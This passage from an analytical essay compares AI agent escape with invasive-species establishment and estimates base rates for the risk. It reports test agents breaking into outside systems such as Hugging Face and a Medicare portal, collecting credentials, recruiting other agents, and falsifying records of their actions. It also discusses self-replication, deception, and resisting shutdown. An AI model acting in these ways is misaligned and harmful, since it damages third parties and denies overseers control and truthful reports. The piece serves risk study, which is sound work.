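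These agents escaped during a test, not while customers were using them. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, but the copies in the test ran without the safeguards that customers' copies have. The nearest biological case is an animal that gets out of a quarantine station. The attack therefore belongs in an estimate of the risk from building models, but not in a rate per release. OpenAI later found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure during this test more than 100-fold. Released agents may therefore misbehave much less often, though this is one company's measurement on one test.

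### Sorting the cases by stage

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one in which a model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an agent broke into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal in June and opened public and non-public files. From mid-May, agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

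| Stage | What is on record | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended action | A model that grades other models tried to upload fraudulent reports | Many cases |
| Action outside the permitted system | Hugging Face, the Medicare portal, the German wiki, the cryptocurrency payment | Many cases |
| Persistence without an operator | Stolen access outlasted the agents that obtained it | No known case of agents persisting |
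| Growth | The message board attracted about 1,200 agents, all started by OpenAI | Recruitment only |
| Serious harm | Stolen data and credentials, delayed research | Some harm, but no known deaths or permanent closures |

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR's wider collection, lists 44 cases. METR took 24 from AI companies' public documents and believes most of those happened in real use. None of the 44 involved an agent that effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. By contrast, METR found that about 7% of the July agents it studied had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though only in small trials.

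#### Persistence

OpenAI accidentally erased an earlier message board in early July while rebuilding the internal software service that hosted it. Agents had set up a new board by 8 July, but these were new agents that OpenAI had launched when it restarted its tests. The board's return therefore doesn't show that the agents were established, although a weed that came back this quickly would look well established. Roadside canola raises the same problem, because spilled seed may keep replacing plants that die out.

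Some things did carry over from earlier agents to later ones. OpenAI had trained the research model while earlier agents were using a message board, so the model may have learned the habit of using it. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

The agents acted on other companies' computers, but the models running them seem to have stayed on OpenAI's. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an AI-generated summary from the end of July, says that no agents left the company's network. OpenAI had shut down all known work with that family of models by 23 July, and it found and stopped one overlooked version on 29 July. Because OpenAI could switch the models off within days, they do not count as an established population.

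#### Growth

Crawley and Tanaka count the recruitment of an existing agent as an addition to a population. By that definition, the July population grew from one agent to more than 50 within hours and to about 1,200 within five days, although OpenAI had started every one of them. When many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, whereas a self-sustaining population would have replaced the agents it lost.

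Recruitment can still make a group dangerous. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it. Such a group can grow no larger than the number of agents the developer is running, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands for these tests.

#### Harm

On the illustrative severity scale for AI, the July attack was at least Moderate, because OpenAI paused some of its training and says this significantly delayed its research. Agents also overloaded the internal software service on 4 July. If that service counts as a unit by itself, the outage was Major, because the service stopped and then resumed.

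The tens rule doesn't cover this harm because it occurred without establishment. A forecaster needs a separate estimate for agents that do damage while their developer is still running them.

### What replication tests show

In the RepliBench tests of early 2025, models struggled to set up copies that would last. But Crawley and Tanaka cite a May 2026 paper by Air, Reworr and colleagues, *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate*, whose main finding is its title. From incidents collected for an assessment in February and March 2026, METR judged that some came close to what agents would need to start a minimal unauthorised operation, but that keeping one going against a determined effort to shut it down appeared well beyond them.

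None of these results is a rate of AI establishment, which depends on three things:

P(establishment) = P(agent tries) × P(it starts copies | it tries) × P(the copies replace their losses | it starts them)

Replication tests mainly measure how often an agent that tries to start copies of itself succeeds, because the researchers tell the model to try. If 1% of releases involve an agent that tries, half of those succeed, and one in ten of the resulting groups lasts, the establishment rate is 0.05%, not 50%.

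Test results also depend on how many attempts a model gets. RepliBench allowed ten, and a model that succeeds on 7% of attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. An escaped agent may not get ten attempts if its first failure alerts someone.

The July attack suggests that the first factor can be low even for very capable agents. The agents in that attack controlled computers at other companies for days, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. However, OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group. An agent that does this might also start more agents if it expected them to help.

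### What an absence of establishment would prove

Suppose developers have made 200 independent releases and none has led to AI establishment. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. For n releases,

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 200 releases the bound is 1.5%.

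A record with no establishments would be strong evidence against the establishment rates borrowed from invasive species. At the tens rule's 10% rate, the chance of no establishment in 200 independent releases is less than one in a billion. A 1% rate would remain plausible, since it would give a 13% chance of the same result.

The bound is much weaker if releases are linked. Ten linked groups, as in the earlier calculation, count as only ten trials, which gives an exact bound of 26%. A 10% rate would then produce a clean record 35% of the time. Since the linked case is more realistic, the record is a reason to lower the 10% estimate somewhat, but not to reject it.

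#### Why billions of conversations don't help

A company could instead cite a billion conversations without AI establishment, which gives an upper bound of three in a billion per conversation rather than 1.5% per release. Both bounds allow for up to three expected establishments, over another billion conversations or another 200 releases, so the smaller figure does not show that the AI is safer.

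Most conversations aren't real trials either. A chatbot without tools has no opportunity to escape when it suggests a recipe. If the billion conversations come from only 20 model versions, there may be as few as 20 independent trials, which would make the bound 14% per version.

### Missing reports

These bounds also assume that people would notice an AI establishment and report it. The known incidents give reason to doubt this. In October, OpenAI added four cases from June to its list, three of which it had learned of only in August or September. The Medicare breach also happened in June, and *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that officials were furious that OpenAI took months to disclose it.

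Staff can also see an incident without recognising what it is. An OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. In late June, responders traced an alert to similar activity but advised that the test didn't need to stop.

Companies may also decide not to publish what they find. OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the wiki incident because it resembled cases it had already shared. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. Outsiders can find some unpublished incidents, as they did with the wiki, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public data usually omit the details needed to understand an incident, such as the agent's reasoning.

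If each establishment has a chance d of reaching the public record, the upper bound rises to about 3/(dn). With n = 200 independent releases, the bound is 3% if the public would hear of half the cases and 15% if it would hear of one in ten. These missing cases would make the establishment rate look too low, whereas the failures missing from biologists' records make it look too high. The value of d depends on what the agents do. People would soon notice a population that shut down a power grid, but one that used a little spare computing power might go unnoticed for years.

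Uneven searching also distorts the record. CTech, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI found further breaches by going back through old logs, so the large number of cases from May and June may partly reflect where investigators looked. A company that never checks its logs could have fewer recorded cases than one that does, even if its problem is worse.

### Growing capability

The 3/n bound applies only if past releases are representative of the next one. An early chatbot that couldn't have copied itself under any conditions provides no evidence about an agent that can. If only the latest 50 of the 200 releases were capable of establishing, the bound rises from 1.5% to about 6%, even if all 50 were independent.

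Newer models may also be harder to monitor. Investigators reconstructed the July attack largely from the agents' written reasoning. According to Fortune, OpenAI has since found that the reasoning of its Astra model reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour. AI establishment could therefore become more likely and harder to detect. On Planned Obsolescence, one of METR's investigators called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

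Safeguards are also changing. OpenAI says it has blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, and that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An estimate of risk based on past releases may therefore be too high for a well-guarded model or too low for a more capable one.

A cautious forecaster would restart the count after each large change in capability or safeguards, which leaves very few trials. With five independent releases and no establishment, the exact upper bound on the establishment rate is 45%. Any lower estimate for the newest models therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as replication tests or the biological rates.

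## Judging where the analogy fails for AI

AI agents differ from plants and animals in ways that affect how far a forecaster can trust the biological rates. Some differences make the rates too high as a guide to AI and others make them too low, so no single correction accounts for them all.

### Design and domestication

Natural selection favoured the kudzu plants that survived and spread, whereas developers train AI agents to be useful to people. An agent has no tendency to keep itself running unless it learns one. Rates from wild species therefore probably overstate how often agents will try to establish themselves. The July attack on Hugging Face fits this view, because the agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

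In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) draws a similar contrast with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Unlike chimpanzees, which did nothing to steer human evolution, people can control many aspects of how they build AI.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, compare AI to domesticated animals instead. They count a population as domesticated if people decide which animals breed, and as feral once the animals escape and breed without human control. By this test, AI models are still domesticated, since developers decide which ones to train and release. Breeders have made many dogs meek by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding. But Boudry and Friederich warn that a domesticated animal isn't necessarily safe, because some breeders wanted fighting dogs, and an army might want lethal AI.

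Feral animals are the best biological test of whether design prevents invasion, and they show that it often doesn't. *Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia et al., 2019) lists dogs, cats, rabbits, pigs, goats, chickens, pigeons and honeybees among the domesticated animals that have formed feral populations. The list can't be used to calculate how often domesticated animals become feral, because it leaves out species that never did and escapes that failed. But Jeschke and Strayer found that animals with close ties to people, including domestic ones, were unusually successful invaders.

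Going feral doesn't simply undo domestication. Gering and colleagues suspect that traits people bred for production, such as fast growth, often help in the wild. California's wild radish, a cross between cultivated radish and a weed, has displaced both parents, and it did better than either in three trial gardens.

The traits that make an animal useful can also make it harmful. People valued cats for catching mice, and the same skill helped feral cats drive island birds to extinction. An AI agent that is good at finding software flaws is useful to a security team and dangerous if it escapes. Training for usefulness is therefore a reason to lower the estimated chance that an agent tries to establish itself, but not the estimated harm if it succeeds.

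### What developers reward and what models learn

Developers also have less control over what a model learns than over what they reward. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks points out that people reward a model for saying what they believe is true. If they are wrong, the model may learn to tell them what they expect to hear.

Tests have the same limitation. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that people can evaluate complex AI systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures easy to miss. Dog breeders face this problem too, but a dog has far fewer ways to do harm.

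Selecting for one trait can also change another. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up groups of 20 agents that solved arithmetic problems. The agents all ran on the same model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. When agents ran out of money, new agents with altered copies of profitable agents' prompts replaced them. Nobody told the agents the rules or whether their answers were right.

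| Condition | Payment rule | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% |
| Length market | A charge for each token (a word or part of one) | 37% | 10% |
| No market | None; agents replaced at random | 38% | 67% |

Nothing in the length market rewarded wrong answers, but accuracy collapsed because agents that wrote less also worked out fewer steps. Selection seems to have caused the collapse, because rewriting the prompts without selection in the third condition didn't lower accuracy. But the researchers chose a task in which they already knew that length and accuracy were linked, so the experiment can't show how often selection has unexpected side effects.

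Animal breeding also has side effects. Domesticated species tend to share a set of physical changes, and one hypothesis is that selecting for tameness causes them by affecting embryonic cells that develop into many parts of the body. A forecaster should therefore correct only partly for the fact that AI is designed.

### Agents that people keep running

An invasive species has to survive without help, but people copy AI agents, pay for their computing power and repair them when they fail. Harm could therefore come from agents that never establish on their own. Suppose a trading firm finds that its agent makes money by quietly manipulating prices. The firm then has a reason to keep the agent running and add more copies. An establishment rate does not measure how often this happens.

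Livestock are the closest biological parallel. People and their livestock make up more than 96% of total mammal mass, according to Boudry and Friederich, and most of those livestock are alive because farmers breed them. *Maladaptation in feral and domesticated animals* lists some of the damage from keeping animals, including greenhouse gases and land conversion, almost none of which would show up in a count of feral cattle.

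Some people pay for AI agents to multiply. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes Spore.fun, an experiment in which an agent can create two "child" agents once its cryptocurrency tokens reach a set total value. The tokens' owners vote on what the new agents will be like. The process resembles reproduction but depends on people buying the tokens.

Support from people can also make an agent harder to remove. Hendrycks notes that a company is much less likely to switch off an agent built into its daily operations than one it can easily do without. Invasion rates are thus too low as a guide to the total harm from AI. There is overwhelming evidence that people maintain agents on a large scale but much less about how often those agents do severe damage, and multiplying an establishment rate by some factor cannot make up for this gap.

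### Selection among AIs

Hendrycks argues that competition will favour selfish AIs, meaning those whose behaviour spreads their own traits at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread more than others. AI agents can meet all three conditions without reproducing biologically, since a company can copy a rival's successful design.

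In one of his examples, some companies tell their agents "don't get caught breaking the law" instead of "don't break the law". These agents have more options and may earn more. If they start as half of all agents, and companies copy them 1.2 times as often as the others, they will make up 86% of agents after ten rounds of copying.

But developers can also retrain agents. If w is the copying advantage and r is the share of rule-evading agents that developers correct in each round, the share of such agents changes from p to

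p′ = pw(1 − r) / (pw + 1 − p)

Rule-evading agents gradually disappear if correction more than offsets the advantage of breaking rules. If developers correct 20% of these agents in each round, w(1 − r) is 0.96, which is below 1, and the agents die out. If developers correct only 10%, their share settles at 40%.

Boudry and Friederich object that the three conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion. Dog breeding meets all three and has produced obedient animals, so the outcome depends on what the breeders want. AI development also differs from natural selection because engineers plan the changes and borrow ideas across product lines.

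In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. They think the comparison with domestication is too reassuring. Farmers bred animals for traits that left people in control of their reproduction, but developers select AI for intelligence, which could help it escape control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Müller and colleagues add that when anyone can download and modify a model, many users do the selecting.

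In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that thousands of separate breeders also produced dogs and medieval crops, and that chess programs became far better than people at chess without becoming harder to control. The second reply is weaker. A chess program can only choose moves, so its good record is little evidence about an agent with internet access.

Both sides agree that agents copying themselves without supervision would be dangerous. Incomplete efforts to remove them would favour the ones best at evading removal, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The two sides disagree about how close we are to such agents, and Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators have no measurable threshold for judging this.

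For now, people control most copying of AI agents, so selection gives little reason to raise the biological rates when applying them to AI. If agents began copying themselves outside human control, those rates could be too low. The correction would be smaller than it first appears, because invasive plants and animals also evolve after they arrive, and the biological rates already include the effects of that evolution.

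### Planning and deception

Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. The same is true of kudzu, but a capable AI agent could work out how its operators plan to stop it and prepare a way around their plans.

Some organisms deceive or manipulate others without planning. Cuckoos lay eggs in other birds' nests, and the rabies virus changes its host's behaviour. But these organisms rely on tricks that evolved over many generations, while an AI agent could invent a new one for the particular defence it faces. Establishment and impact rates for invasive species therefore probably underestimate the rates for AI agents that can plan well and have a reason to persist.

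People disagree about whether most agents would have such a reason. Under the theory of instrumental convergence, almost any goal gives an agent a reason to survive and gain resources, because it can't finish its task once it is switched off. Boudry finds this argument weak and speculative, and thinks a drive for self-preservation has to come from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. But even an agent without a lasting drive may cause trouble by resisting a single shutdown that would interrupt its work.

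Boudry also argues that apparent deception by language models is mostly a continuation of the stories they learned from, so a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will write like one. That may explain some staged tests, but it is less convincing for the July agents that falsified records of their own actions. A false record misleads investigators whatever the cause. The evidence for deception is now fairly good, but the evidence that agents can plan for their own long-term survival is still weak.

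### Copying without reproduction

An AI agent with access to model weights and a suitable computer can make an exact copy of itself that works immediately, whereas rabbits need time to breed and their young differ from their parents. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit instructions to do so.

A single AI copy can be enough to start a group, so establishment rates from animals that need mates will tend to be too low for AI. Many organisms, including bacteria and many dandelions, can also multiply without a mate. Agents that must cooperate to obtain computers could still face a population threshold, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model.

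Exact copying also slows evolution by selection. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses replicate without any source of variation, so selection has no differences to act on. AI developers, however, can produce variation in other ways. Animals can't pass on learned skills through their genes, but later AI models can inherit learned improvements from earlier ones. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares this to Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life.

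### Computers, electricity and recall

An escaped AI agent depends on people for its servers and accounts, which they can shut down, whereas kudzu lives on rain and sunlight that people can't cut off. Most species' establishment rates are therefore too high to use as estimates for AI. However, city mice also depend on people and are still hard to eliminate.

Boudry calls computer viruses the closest analogue to feral AIs. Virus writers and defenders have been in an arms race for decades without a true catastrophe, because defenders have adapted before any virus reached every computer. In one respect, this record is a better guide to AI than the record of birds, because viruses and AI agents both depend on computers. But a virus can't think of a new attack when an old one fails. It can also run on almost any computer, while a large AI model needs much more powerful hardware.

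Developers can also change or withdraw every copy they host, as OpenAI's response to the July attack showed. Nothing in nature corresponds to this, since even a successful eradication means finding the animals one by one. There is strong evidence, then, that establishment rates from wild species are too high for hosted models. But developers can't change or withdraw weights that people have downloaded, and an update can spread a new fault to every hosted copy at once.

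### Speed

AI agents can act faster than any plant can spread, as the July attack showed. Hendrycks estimates that processors run at least a million times faster than neurons, which could give an AI the equivalent of 11 days to think for each second a person has. This exaggerates the practical difference, because processor speed is a poor measure of how long a model takes to finish a task.

Speed alone makes introductions succeed sooner but doesn't change the share that eventually succeed. That share rises only if defenders can't speed up as much. Defenders also have AI tools, but people still have to notice an incident and agree on a response, which took weeks in some of OpenAI's cases. Biological rates therefore underestimate the chance of harm within a short period, and possibly the chance of eventual harm. Bacteria are the closest match among organisms because some divide several times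 an hour.

### Objections to analogies and reference classes

Some critics reject arguing about AI by analogy altogether. One of their objections is that people choose analogies for the picture they evoke. Someone who compares an AI to a baby chimpanzee that may attack its owner as an adult could equally have compared it to a golden retriever. These critics would rather argue from how AI systems work.

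TechRadar covered *Evolvable AI* under the headline *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, but the quoted phrase appears neither in the article nor in the research centre's statement. The statement compares AI to bacteria and pests that become resistant, which supports a narrower claim about imperfect control.

The objection is sound when someone cites a harmful introduced plant, such as kudzu, and leaves out a useful one, such as wheat. It is weaker against a count of introductions, which includes harmless species and failed introductions. But the forecaster still chooses to count alien species, and livestock or computer viruses might be just as suitable. Where direct evidence about AI exists, such as tests of whether agents can copy themselves, it should replace the biological figure for that step.

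Manheim makes a more specific case in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, which concerns pathogens:

- Pathogens attack bodies, which have evolved defences, while AI could attack computers, infrastructure and political institutions as well.
- Governments spend heavily on public health, while few people work on managing AI risk.
- Doctors and laboratories follow established rules for reporting diseases, while AI developers had no comparable rules when Manheim wrote.

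The first point also applies to most alien species, which do harm in a limited number of ways. It suggests that harm rates from biology underestimate how often a versatile agent would do harm, though nobody has measured by how much. The third point is a reason to distrust a low count of AI incidents. Companies now publish reports of some incidents, but often late.

One reader replied to Manheim that it makes no sense to ask whether the similarities outweigh the differences overall. A difference matters only if it undermines the particular point someone is using the analogy to make. This is also the better way to judge the invasive species analogy. The ability to recall a model weakens the case for borrowing an establishment rate, but it doesn't affect whether a forecaster should count failed releases.

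Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objects to how people argue from reference classes. Freitas-Groff explains that much of Yudkowsky's complaint is that people use the "outside view", a forecast from past cases, to end a conversation. If someone objects that AI is different, the forecaster can answer that base rates often work even when they feel wrong. In the invasion analogy, this would mean arguing that 10% of introduced species establish, so 10% of AI releases will too, and refusing to discuss differences such as recall or planning.

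Freitas-Groff replies that a reference class should be a starting point, and favours adjusting the odds from there by an odds ratio for each further argument. For example, a 10% chance of establishment is odds of 1 to 9. If a forecaster divides those odds by five because the developer can recall the model, the chance falls to about 2%. If the forecaster then multiplies the odds by three because the model can plan, the chance rises to about 6%.

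This answers Yudkowsky's complaint, but nobody has measured either multiplier, and the two aren't independent, since a planning agent might copy itself somewhere the developer can't reach. If the multipliers for several differences are this uncertain, they can affect the forecast more than the choice of 10% or 50% as a starting point.

| Difference | Invasion rates as a guide to AI | Evidence | Organisms that share the feature |
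|---|---|---|---|
| Training to serve people | Too high for attempts to establish; no clear error for harm afterwards | Moderate | Domesticated animals and crops |
| Side effects of training | Reduce the correction for design | Moderate, partly from one small experiment | Domesticated animals |
| Maintenance by people | Too low for total harm | Strong for maintenance, weak for severe harm | Livestock and crops |
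| Selection among agents | Little error now; too low if agents copy themselves unsupervised | Weak | Resistant bacteria and pests |
| Planning and deception | Too low for capable agents | Fairly good for deception, weak for long-term planning | None fully; cuckoos deceive without planning |
| Exact, immediate copying | Too low for small groups | Strong for copying, weak for persistence | Bacteria and many dandelions |
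| Dependence on computers and power | Too high for establishment | Strong | House mice in cities, in part |
| Updates and recall | Too high for hosted models; little error for downloaded ones | Strong | None |
| Speed | Too low over short periods; unclear in the long run | Strong for fast action, weak for its effect on the rate | Bacteria |
| Many kinds of target | Too low for harm | Weak | None |
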